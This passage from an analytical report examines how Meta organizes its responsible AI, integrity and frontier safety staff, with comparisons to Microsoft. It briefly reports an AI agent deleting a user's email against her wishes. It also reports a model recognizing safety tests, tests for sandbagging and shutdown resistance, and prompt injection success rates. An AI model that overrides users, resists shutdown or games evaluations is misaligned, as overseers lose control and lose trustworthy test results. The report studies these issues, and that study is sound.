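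Microsoft kept the people who wrote the rules but lost a team that explained them. Meta, by contrast, sent its specialists to places where they could explain the rules, but in its statement it promised only support for "cross-Meta efforts" and named nobody to lead them.

A visible budget helps outsiders track staffing. Reporters could describe Responsible AI's decline from nearly 40 people to about 25 because those people belonged to a single team. After Meta broke up the team in November 2023, outsiders would not have known if the company had doubled or halved its safety staff.

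In its first transparency report, in 2024, Microsoft said its responsible AI community had grown from 350 to over 400 members in the second half of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) notes that only somewhat more than half of them worked on responsible AI full-time, and that the additions included existing employees. Center for AI Policy's *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) counted the 400 as 300 full-time jobs, divided that by an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees, and concluded that at most about 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce worked on responsible AI. Both inputs are rough, but there was no equivalent staff count for Meta from which to make a similar estimate.

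However, visibility also makes a team with its own name and budget easy to cut in a bad year, as happened to Responsible Innovation in 2022. Staff spread across thirty teams are harder to fire all at once, but their absence is also harder to notice.

### Doing both

The two arguments are mostly compatible. The people who fix a model need to be close to it, and whoever judges whether it is ready must not need it to ship, but a company can give these jobs to different people. Kompella advises clients to involve ethics staff during development and to keep a separate layer for risk, legal and compliance oversight.

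Microsoft is organized roughly like this. Months after the 2023 cut, Microsoft (2023) described a mix of top-down and distributed governance, with responsible AI leads and "champs" in the product groups working alongside the central office. That October Microsoft also said its AI Red Team, whose members try to make systems misbehave, was independent of the teams building products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the year to June 2026 the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and handled more than 450 cases under a separate process for sensitive uses, such as systems that affect access to healthcare.

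Those are counts of reviews, and it's hard to say how tough the reviewers were without knowing how many launches Microsoft delayed or stopped. There are also conflicting interests at the top of the structure. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, co-leads the council that oversees responsible AI, and he was one of the two executives who Montgomery said wanted the models out fast. Still, outsiders at least know where to direct their questions, because Microsoft has a published standard and an identifiable central office, neither of which Meta's statement about the breakup gave them.

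### What would show that embedding worked

Meta's claim was testable. It said that moving people closer to products would help it do responsible AI work at a larger scale, and several kinds of evidence would bear on that:

- how long before launch safety staff joined each project, compared with earlier projects
- how many of their recommendations the product teams adopted, and how often a launch slipped as a result
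- who wrote their performance reviews, and whether finding a serious problem helped or hurt them
- results from the same safety tests on products built before and after the move

Test scores alone would not show whether the 2023 breakup affected safety, because a better refusal rate in 2024 might owe more to new training methods than to the reorganization. The best comparison would be between product groups that received former Responsible AI staff and similar groups that didn't.

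The statements that reporters quoted in November 2023 contain none of this, and no promise to publish it later. By then Meta had about a year of experience with partial embedding and could have cited a result. It had told Bove in March that most former Responsible Innovation members were working directly with product teams, and that it had already brought Responsible AI staff closer to product design.

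A later study of whether embedded staff had made Meta's chatbots better for teenagers would also have had little baseline evidence to compare against. In September 2023 Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, and 28 chatbot characters in a test version. Senator Ed Markey asked whether Meta had researched their social and emotional effects on young users, and to see any such research. In its reply of October 25, Meta (2023) listed parental notices, a teen guide, feedback tools and other safeguards, but supplied no research. Asked what tests it had run for discrimination, it described red teaming, fine-tuning and filters in general terms and said it was taking steps to reduce bias.

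### Into Llama

In its submission to the British government, Meta says it built on the work of FAIR and Responsible AI in developing its approach to the Llama models and its new generative AI features. The submission doesn't say which methods carried over or who brought them.

System cards are one Responsible AI project that can be traced. The team had released more than 20 of them, mostly for the recommendation systems on Facebook and Instagram. The submission reports 22 existing cards and announces two more, for generating text and images. A format associated with the central team had therefore spread to generative AI a month before Meta moved anyone. That is a small point in favor of the central team, though it is unclear from the submission who wrote the new cards. The cards are also only documentation, and explaining a system to the public is very different from deciding whether to release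 it.

The people who moved are harder to trace, because neither Meta's statement nor the press reports on it name them. Author lists on later Llama papers could help place individuals, but they wouldn't show what those people could decide or whether anyone had listened to them. In May 2025 Meta also reorganized the group that most of them had joined, splitting its AI organization into smaller teams in the hope of developing products faster, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Any safety specialists still embedded there would have had to move with the teams they worked in.

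## Integrity work and frontier safety compared

After the 2023 breakup, outsiders could no longer track the size of Meta's responsible AI staff. But Meta has for years published a much bigger figure of 40,000 people working on safety and security, which largely reflects integrity work. It was already using that figure in 2021, two years before it launched Meta AI.

Integrity staff review existing posts, ads and accounts and decide whether to remove them. Frontier safety staff assess whether a model could cause or enable severe harm, usually before it is released to the public.

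| | Integrity | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| What staff assess | Posts, ads and accounts | A model |
| Harm | Frequent and measurable | Rare or unprecedented, and severe |
| Main methods | Classifiers, human reviewers, prevalence estimates | Capability tests, red teaming, uplift studies |
| Legal driver | Content laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act | Newer laws, alongside Meta's own Framework |

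(A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as scam or not a scam.)

Integrity problems are common enough to count. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) said it acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. There is no comparable count of biological attacks planned with a chatbot, and frontier safety aims to prevent any from happening.

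The law has shaped integrity work for longer than it has shaped frontier safety. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms publish transparency reports twice a year, and Meta moved its own reports to the same schedule, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta still publishes its main enforcement report voluntarily, according to Maynard, who compiles a dataset from it. Meta wrote the first version of its frontier safety Framework in February 2025, months before California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish such a document. The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from April 2026.

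### How Meta measures prevalence

Prevalence is the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) compared it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Prevalence is based on views because a post that nobody sees does little harm.

Suppose an app records 1,000,000 views in a day and three posts break its rules. One gets 1,800 views and the others get 100 each:

prevalence = (1,800 + 100 + 100) / 1,000,000 = 0.2%

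If moderators delete the two small posts before anyone sees them, they remove two thirds of the bad posts, but prevalence only falls to 0.18%. If they leave those up and stop the big one after 300 views, prevalence falls to 0.05%.

The real rate for violent and graphic content on Facebook is close to the 0.2% in this example. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at 0.20–0.21% of views in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier, and attributes the rise to world events.

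Meta can't label every view, so it labels a sample. If reviewers check 100,000 random views and find 205 violations, they estimate that 0.205% of views contain violations. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated proportion and n is the sample size. Here it is about 0.014 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18% to 0.23%. Narrowing the interval to 0.20% to 0.21% would take about 3.1 million labeled views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to save labor by having one model help choose the sample and a language model label it. Its data come from outside Meta.

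Small labeling errors matter a lot when violations are this rare. If labelers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless views, a true prevalence of 0.2% will look like 0.3%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views, to a change in training that affected how reviewers labeled the samples. According to the report, Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models enforce the rules and label the samples, they may miss the same posts both times, and prevalence will look lower than it is.

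Even so, prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before a user reported it. The 95% figure for hate speech that DeepLearning.AI cited against Hao was a proactive rate. Facebook (2021) itself called prevalence its most important metric.

Neither number measures how often Meta removes harmless posts. Meta publishes a separate figure for that, called precision, which is the share of its removals that were correct. Precision averaged about 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be true because most posts are harmless and Meta never removes them.

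### Testing for harms that haven't happened

Nobody can sample a harm that hasn't happened yet, so frontier safety staff test what a model is able to do. For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten tries at each. The score, pass@10, is the chance that at least one try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

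A model that solves a puzzle on 13% of its tries has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. This measure is called pass@10, and 75% is the level at which Meta moves on to harder and more realistic tests. Prevalence is an average over everything users see, whereas pass@10 is closer to what a persistent attacker could get out of the model.

Meta typically runs these tests on a version of the model without safeguards, to find the upper limit of the risk. Red teamers may then attack the safeguards. In an uplift study, Meta gives some people the model and compares them with a control group that has only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and older AI models.

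### What the 40,000 people do

In 2018 Facebook was doubling its safety and security teams to 20,000 people, including 7,500 content reviewers, according to an installment of its *Hard Questions* series (2018). A headcount of 40,000 appears in Wagner's *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (2021), and later in Meta's statement on the 2022 midterms (2022), its *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet 2* and testimony to Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca, 2024). Meta's February post about the 2026 US elections (2026) gives a spending total but no headcount.

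| Date | People | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 (target for the year) | not given |
| October 2019 | over 35,000 | not given |
| September 2021 | 40,000 | over $13 billion since the 2016 US election |
| 2022 | over 40,000 | about $5 billion in 2021 alone |
| 2024, US election fact sheet | around 40,000 | over $20 billion since 2016 |
| October 2024, Canadian testimony | 40,000 | over $50 billion since 2016 |
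| February 2026 | not given | over $30 billion in the last decade |

The $50 billion figure, which Meta's head of public policy for Canada gave in testimony, doesn't fit with the rest. Even if it was in Canadian dollars, it would be far above the company's other figure for 2024.

The headcount included outside contractors who focus on content moderation, a spokesman told Wagner, so it isn't a count of employees. Meta's partner companies employed over 15,000 reviewers in January 2022, according to Meta (2022). The description of the workforce also varies by occasion. The 2024 fact sheet describes all 40,000 as working on safety and security "for global elections".

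Meta doesn't break out frontier safety in any of these totals. If it had 50 frontier safety specialists and doubled that number, the total would rise from 40,000 to 40,050, which Meta would still round to 40,000. Replacing 10,000 moderators with software would cut the total by a quarter without changing the company's ability to test for bioweapons risk. The spending figures don't break out frontier safety either. In the Framework, Meta promises its director of alignment and risk "sufficient" people, money and computing power, but gives no amounts.

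### Reorganizations and cuts

Meta has also reorganized its integrity work repeatedly. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political misinformation, and spread its members among other teams. Frances Haugen, a former member who leaked internal documents, publicly criticized the decision the next year. The company said it had folded the work into a larger integrity group, much the same defense Meta gave for breaking up Responsible AI.

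In January 2025 Meta changed its moderation rules as well as its teams. It replaced its US fact-checking program with Community Notes, which users write and rate, and focused its automated enforcement mainly on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta said it wanted to make fewer mistakes. NPR, in a report carried by WYSU (2025), connects the wider loosening of Meta's guardrails with Zuckerberg's efforts to win favor with President Trump.

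Meta's 2026 cuts came as it automated more of its content moderation. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and more on advanced AI to enforce its rules. Those vendors have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Language models had taken over roughly half of human moderation requests, and Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times story summarized in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May and called off planning for a second round in November, according to Reuters's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026).

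By November 2026, employees were telling the Guardian about "skeleton teams" in moderation, but accounts of the size of the cuts differ. Layoffs cut some groups by half or two thirds according to bdnews24's summary, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), while *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some teams kept half or two thirds of their people. Employees said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users had trouble getting mistakes fixed. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, against 210 in all of 2025, though the count also depends on how many people report to the group.

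Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. These figures are averages, and a system can improve on average while getting worse at specific tasks, such as moderating Turkish satire. Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the systems' precision for each language.

Meta reportedly told moderation staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own frontier model, Muse Spark, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A weakness in Muse Spark can now become an integrity problem, even if the model passes every test for catastrophic risk.

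### Four tests for a catastrophic risk

Meta sets four tests for a harm to enter the Framework, and the harm must pass all of them:

- **Plausible:** staff can identify a causal path to the harm and at least one scenario along it that they can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** people can't already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using existing tools other than general-purpose AI.
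- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent or repair them.

A novice making a biological weapon with a model's help could pass all four tests. Hate speech fails at least the "net new" test, since people can produce it in bulk without AI. The baseline for that test is a world without general-purpose AI, so Meta can't drop a risk merely because a rival's chatbot already allows it.

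The last test excludes most slow harms. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly fixable, says they "remain serious", and leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes". It doesn't name the processes or the teams. Meta promises testing before release and published results for weapons risks, but not for these harms.

A reasonable argument for a narrow list of harms is that staff can test whether a model helps someone break into a network, and block a release on the result, but can't run a lab test for whether it will make a country more polarized over ten years. However, this sorts harms partly by how easy they are to test, and a slow harm could still turn out to be larger.

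### Fraud at scale

The Framework covers fraud, even though fraud sounds like an integrity problem. Meta lists "significant financial loss" from scaled-up fraud, extortion and scams as a catastrophic outcome. One example is pig butchering, in which a scammer befriends someone over weeks or months and then talks them into a fake investment. Meta worries about AI that could run tens of thousands of realistic accounts at once and launder the proceeds with little human help.

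The scenario is clearly plausible, but it is catastrophic only if many separate losses count as one outcome. It is net new because AI could lower the cost of running scams. Many scam centers now depend on trafficking and forced labor, as Meta (2026) notes in its human rights report, and AI could do the work without them. The timing test is harder to meet, since the victim loses the money gradually and a bank may recover some of it. Meta could answer that laundered money is mostly gone for good, but it doesn't explain how it applied the four tests to fraud. If many small, gradual losses can count as a catastrophe here, it is harder to see why they couldn't elsewhere.

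To test a model for this risk, Meta looks for the biggest bottlenecks in today's fraud operations and checks whether the model could remove them. Meta says it will set a threshold for each relevant capability, but it gives no numbers, though it does for the hacking puzzles.

Integrity staff work directly on stopping scams. In 2025 Meta removed over 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centers.

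Meta needs both integrity work and frontier safety because each can catch cases that the other misses. If a gang runs scams on Instagram using another company's model, testing Muse doesn't help, but integrity staff can find the accounts. If the gang downloads Muse Spark Open and texts its victims instead, Meta's integrity staff will never see the messages, and only testing and safety training before release could have helped.

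### Emotional reliance on a chatbot

*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes a man with cognitive difficulties who exchanged romantic messages with "Big Sis Billie", one of Meta's chatbot characters. The chatbot's messages insisted it was a real person and proposed meeting in New York. The man fell on the way there and died. This case shows how severe the harm can be, but a single case can't be used to estimate how common it is.

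Emotional reliance could pass some of the four tests. The path to harm is easy to describe, and a companion that is always available and answers in fluent prose is fairly new. It would take research to find out whether the harm is widespread and severe enough to be catastrophic. Emotional reliance most clearly fails the last test, because it builds up over weeks or months and Meta can change the chatbot in the meantime. A death is irreversible, but Meta applies the test to the large-scale outcome, not to each victim.

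Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji complained that the 2025 version of the policy didn't mention harms to children or to users' health. The 2026 version lists long-term dependence on AI among "emerging" risks that need more research, but this refers to human supervisors losing the skill to check or override AI systems, not to lonely users becoming attached to them.

That leaves integrity and product safety staff, whose usual methods are poorly suited to this problem. Someone could talk to a chatbot for four hours every night without seeing a message that breaks a rule, so the measured prevalence of violations would be zero. To detect the problem, Meta would have to follow users over time. For example, it could randomly give some users a version that encourages breaks, and months later compare their sleep and social contact with those of other users.

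The rules themselves may also be bad. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist, had approved it, and Meta changed its rules only after news coverage. They conclude that Meta deliberately put engagement before safety, but the document is stronger evidence that a harmful rule passed a review by several departments than it is of Meta's motive.

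### Does integrity experience carry over?

Integrity experience clearly applies to frontier safety in some ways. Integrity investigators have spent years dealing with opponents who change tactics when caught, and the people who take down scam centers know where fraud gangs get stuck, which Meta needs to know for its fraud tests. Once a model is running on Meta's servers, much of its safety depends on classifiers, rate limits, identity checks and abuse monitoring. Integrity teams have long used similar tools. They also know how to estimate a rare event from a sample and how to check the work of the people who label it.

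Much frontier safety work happens before a model has any users. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone fix a failed step in growing a virus takes a biologist, and experience moderating posts is no substitute. Integrity teams also learn regularly from their mistakes, because users appeal wrongful removals and missed types of scam turn up in later samples. Frontier safety staff who misjudge a weapons risk may find out only after an attack. They also have to deal with models that recognize tests, as Muse Spark often did.

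Frontier safety tolerates some errors, as integrity work does. An integrity team that gets one removal in eleven wrong is doing a normal job, which might teach its members to tolerate errors. In an example in the Framework, Meta would accept a model that refuses or safely answers 80% of the requests in a bioweapons test, and 40% when testers use typical attacks.

Integrity experience is probably most useful for fraud and for monitoring models that Meta hosts. It is much less useful for biological risks or loss of control, where the hard part is knowing what to test. For open-weight models, most of the monitoring skills cannot be applied after release.

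## Safety and alignment staff inside Meta Superintelligence Labs

Most of Meta's published frontier safety work comes from MSL, which also trains the models. Meta has named several safety teams there, but it has not published an organization chart or a headcount. Because the team names also differ between documents, the number of teams is uncertain.

### The teams that sign the reports

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, credits two teams, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team", and names no individual authors. The same two teams signed the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), about a version of the model that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), about the July update.

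The first name covers three jobs: preparedness (testing for catastrophic risks before release), red teaming and alignment. Meta may have one team for all three, or three teams that share a byline. There is some evidence of a distinct alignment team in a profile by MATS, a program for AI safety researchers, of a Meta research scientist who works on "the alignment team" at MSL. The scientist studies what they call model psychology, and hopes to shape a model's values early in training so that those values last through the later stages. As an example of this work, the profile links to the part of the April report in which Meta tests the model's personality and interviews it about itself.

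That is very different from testing for weapons risks, and the April report covers both. Its more than 150 pages deal with topics including laboratory troubleshooting, hacking, flattery, privacy and sandbagging (when a model does badly on a test on purpose), and few people could be expert in all of them.

Meta doesn't explain what the AI Security Team contributed. The team may have run the hacking tests, or it may protect the model's weights from theft, which Meta also covers in the reports. Protecting the weights wouldn't require it to assess whether the model is safe to release.

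Meta worked with outside consultants from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio on its chemical and biological assessments. An external red team found a handful of ways around Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta blocked most of them in its assistant before launch.

### The teams in job advertisements

Meta's job advertisements give more names for safety teams. In December 2025, its *AI Research Scientist* listing sought applicants for a Safety Alignment team within MSL. The duties included building datasets, fine-tuning models to follow Meta's safety policies, and making tools to monitor and quickly address new risks. The base salary was $177,000 to $251,000. In April 2026, Meta's *Research Engineer* listing offered a similar job on a "Safety System and Foundations" team, with "AI Trust" in the job title.

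The duties in the two listings match almost word for word. The phrase "novel safety alignment techniques" in the first becomes "novel, systemic, and foundational safety techniques" in the second. Meta may have renamed the team between December and April, or a recruiter may have reused the text for a neighboring team. The "AI Safety Systems and Guardrails" job on Meta's engineering site could also belong to the same group.

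| Name | Where it appears | Work | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment | Reports, April–July 2026 | Catastrophic-risk tests, red teaming, studies of model behavior | Safety Alignment, at least in part |
| AI Security | Same reports | Not described separately | No clear match |
| Safety Alignment | Job listing, December 2025 | Safety training, evaluation and monitoring tools | Safety System and Foundations |
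| Safety System and Foundations | Job listing, April 2026 | Nearly identical to Safety Alignment | Safety Alignment |
| AI Trust | Title of the April listing | Not described separately | Safety System and Foundations, or a larger unit that includes it |
| AI Safety Systems and Guardrails | Listing on Meta's engineering site | Safety systems and guardrails, judging by the title | Safety System and Foundations |

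These six names could refer to as few as two groups. Meta doesn't give a reporting line for any of them in the reports or the two MSL listings.

The overlaps matter because the listings are mainly for people who change the model, while the reports mainly assess it. If one team does both, the people who train a model to refuse dangerous requests also grade its refusals. They would know where to look for weaknesses, but their assessment would not be independent.

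### Who leads the work

Summer Yue is the best-known person in this part of Meta. Yue spent six years at Google DeepMind and became vice president of research at Scale AI, Alexandr Wang's company. Yue then moved to MSL to work on alignment and safety alongside Wang, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). This source is weak and misspells Yue's surname as "U", but its account fits Meta's later April 2026 report, for which Yue was the contact.

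Yue's exact position is harder to establish. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* describes Yue both as MSL's director of alignment and as its director of safety and alignment. Meta's June report mentions an unnamed "Director of Alignment and Risk" who helps oversee releases along with the chief AI officer. This is probably Yue, since MSL is unlikely to have two directors with such similar titles.

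It's less clear whether Yue still held Meta's most important frontier safety post in late 2026. The cover page of the June report listed Nathaniel Li and Yue as contacts, while the July report listed only Li. This change doesn't show whether Yue had handed over some duties, changed jobs or left, or whether Li simply managed the later reports.

Yue's own reporting line is also uncertain. A direct line to Wang would fit their history and the roles Meta describes. In that case, Yue's staff would be an embedded team, because Wang is responsible for building the models they assess.

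### The deleted email

Yue drew brief public attention in February 2026 when an AI agent started deleting her email against her wishes and she had to scramble to stop it, according to 404 Media. She called it a "rookie mistake". The outlet noted the irony, since Yue was supposedly the person at Meta making sure that powerful AI tools don't act against people's interests.

The story is about one person's inbox, so it shows very little about Yue's team. It doesn't show how many people test Meta's models, how well they do it or whether Wang listens to them.

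The incident illustrates a problem the team has to solve. Yue blamed herself, calling it a rookie mistake, but the agent's behavior was also a problem. Most people who use agents will be rookies, and a product that can delete all their email after an ordinary mistake isn't safe enough for them. Meta has since been preparing its own agent, Hatch. Zuckerberg has said that agents will soon help people with their health, relationships and finances, and The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* describes an "extensive effort" to make Hatch safe before release.

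### The Virtue AI hires

Agents were also the reason for Meta's most prominent safety hires of 2026. In late June, three founders of Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, joined MSL with other members of their team. Virtue AI sold tools that automatically attack a company's AI systems to find flaws, and guardrails that block bad behavior while a system is running. An internal memo quoted in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* described keeping products and agents safe as "foundational" as Meta shipped them to billions of people. Meta hired the Virtue AI staff without buying the whole company and did not disclose the terms.

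This is one of the few cases where the reporting lines are known. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, the head of products and applied research, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR.

Li and Song were therefore placed on the product side, under the executive in charge of shipping the products. Koyejo joined a research lab, where there is less pressure to launch but also less contact with the products. None of the three was to report to Yue, at least on paper. Either Meta wanted safety specialists in several places, or it had no single head of safety for them to report to.

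Song's job also seems to have extended well beyond safety. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) gives Song's title as vice president of AI research and reports that Song sees "economically valuable" agents as the next frontier. Anyone counting Meta's safety staff that month would have had to decide whether to include Song, a safety expert with a general research title.

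Meta ended the arrangement after about three months. A spokesperson told Gold that it "didn't work out as planned". Meta blamed a clash of working styles, but that explanation is only its side of the story and could mean almost anything, from a quarrel about deadlines to academics disliking corporate life.

It also isn't clear that everyone left. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean report, lists the three founders among the June hires and reports that Meta dismissed staff recruited from Virtue AI, but doesn't specify whether all three were dismissed. Koyejo worked in a different part of MSL from the other two and could in principle have stayed.

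### Cuts and other departures

The October 2025 job cuts at MSL spared TBD Lab, so their effect on safety depends on which group the safety staff worked in. Those in FAIR or the products group could have lost colleagues or their own jobs. Meta gave totals for the affected groups but no separate figure for safety staff. The effect of the company-wide layoffs of May 2026 on safety is unclear for the same reason.

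News about individual departures doesn't help much in tracking safety staff. In MSL's first months, reporters wrote about people such as Ethan Knight, who left TBD Lab after less than a month, according to techyes' *Meta ai superintelligence lab departures scale zuckerberg memo*, which draws on reporting by The Verge. The article doesn't describe anyone it names as safety staff. But journalists were following the expensive researchers Meta had hired to build superintelligence, and would probably have missed an engineer who worked on refusals and quietly went to a competitor.

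The Virtue AI episode is the clearest known loss of safety staff from MSL. Meta could have had larger losses, or replaced everyone who left, without outsiders noticing.

### What Meta told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked developers directly about their safety teams in a survey for its 2026 ratings. It wanted three things from any company with a team focused on technical safety research:

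- the team's name
- its mission, with immediate product safety kept separate from longer-term research
- the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once

Meta gave the names of the two teams that sign its reports, with a link to the April report. It did not describe their missions or give a number. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) prints the answers side by side, and other developers weren't much more forthcoming about staff numbers:

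| Developer | Teams or areas named | Leaders named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | Johannes Heidecke, Mia Glaese | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | None | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | None | 10+ |
| Meta | Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment; AI Security | None | Not given |

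Google DeepMind also took part in the survey but apparently left this question blank.

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all withheld a headcount, so it would be unfair to single Meta out. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to give a number, and its "10+" is a minimum. Z.ai also described its team's work as immediate product safety, such as classifiers and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), so the team may do little longer-term research.

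Meta's answer was less detailed than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. OpenAI said who runs its two main groups and that people there work on specific problems, such as scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Anthropic linked to pages about several of its teams. Meta did not make clear whether anyone at MSL does interpretability research full-time, or whether all the safety staff are busy testing the next release. The second possibility is a worry because Meta released Muse Spark, Muse Spark Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1 within a few months.

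Meta's answer is still better than nothing. In the same index, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that Elon Musk's xAI had "a meaningful safety team". The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so Meta's answer predates the Virtue AI hires.

### Judging size and influence from the outside

The Safety Alignment listing shows that MSL was looking for experienced researchers with doctorates and was ready to pay them well. Meta uses the plural, "scientists", but doesn't say how many it wanted to hire. Even if Meta filled every vacancy, the team would not have grown if the new hires only replaced people who had left.

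A full author list would be an unreliable count of permanent safety staff, because it could include consultants and engineers who spent a week on one test and leave out people who worked on safeguards but wrote nothing. If the list had 80 names, the permanent safety staff could easily number 30 or 120. A byline with only team names is even less useful for counting people.

The amount of published work gives a rough lower limit on the number of safety staff. The three reports from April to July 2026 total nearly 300 pages, and Meta published them within about ten weeks. Three or four people could not have done all the testing behind them. Any more specific estimate is very uncertain because many tests are automated, the later reports reuse methods from the first, and outside firms helped. MSL had thousands of employees in 2025, so even a hundred safety specialists would be a small percentage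 of its staff.

The test results may be the best public evidence of the staff's influence, because they show whether Meta fixed the problems the staff had found. In April, Meta reported that Muse Spark was weaker than some competitors against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Meta treated this result as a baseline for future products, since its assistant didn't yet have most of the tools such an attacker would exploit. Muse Spark 1.1 gave outside developers those tools. By then, according to Meta, the share of attacks that succeeded on the first try in one test had fallen from 11.9% to 0.7%. On a test of agentic misalignment, which covers behavior such as resisting shutdown, the score fell from 47.7 to 1.1, where zero is best.

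Such large improvements suggest that people who could change the training took these weaknesses seriously. The Virtue AI team can't have contributed much, because it had been at Meta for only about two weeks when version 1.1 came out. The improvement may not all reflect better safety, since developers can train a model to do well on known tests without making it equally safe elsewhere, and Muse Spark often recognized public tests. The results also don't show which team made the changes, or whether its members had to argue for them.

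Fixing a model before launch also suits almost everyone at Meta, including the people who most want to ship it, so this kind of influence is easy for safety staff to have. A harder test would be a case in which safety staff wanted a delay and Wang or Friedman didn't. The job listings, bylines and survey answers don't show how that disagreement would end.

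## Automated review of product risks

Most of Meta's launches are changes to its apps, such as a new sharing button or a different way of ranking videos. Even a small change can expose private data or put a child in touch with a stranger, so Meta checks new features before launch in a process it now calls risk review. (Frontier models go through a separate approval process under the Framework.) Until 2025, people did most of the checking, and they could hold up a launch, which the Responsible AI team never had the power to do.

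### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The review grew out of a dispute between Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2012 they settled a case about how Facebook handled users' information. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), the settlement required a privacy program that addressed the risks of new and existing products. Facebook also had to undergo an outside privacy audit every two years for twenty years. The agency could not fine Facebook for the original conduct, but the FTC (2012) said it could seek penalties if Facebook broke the settlement order.

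In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had broken an earlier FTC order, partly by failing to maintain a proper privacy program. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accepted the much more detailed rules in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). Before it launches a new or modified product that uses personal data, the company must assess the risks to that data, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice. It must also record the outcome, such as approved, approved on conditions, or rejected. If the privacy risk is material, as with a product aimed at minors, the company must write a fuller statement that includes any known safeguards it rejected and why.

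These rules set strict procedures but leave the final decision to the company. The law firm Kelley Drye pointed out that Facebook could still do things with serious new privacy implications, only more slowly and after more deliberation. The clause on reviews also doesn't require a human to carry them out.

The order covers only personal data. Its use of the word "integrity" refers to protecting data from corruption or falsification, not to Meta's integrity work. A feature that spreads misinformation or keeps teenagers awake late at night could fully comply with the order. Meta's reviews for those harms depended on other laws or on its own policies.

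### What human reviewers could block

Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy and compliance for Meta's products, wrote in January 2025 that more than 3,000 employees supported the privacy program and that the company reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month (Protti, 2025, *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy*). He didn't say how many of those employees were reviewers.

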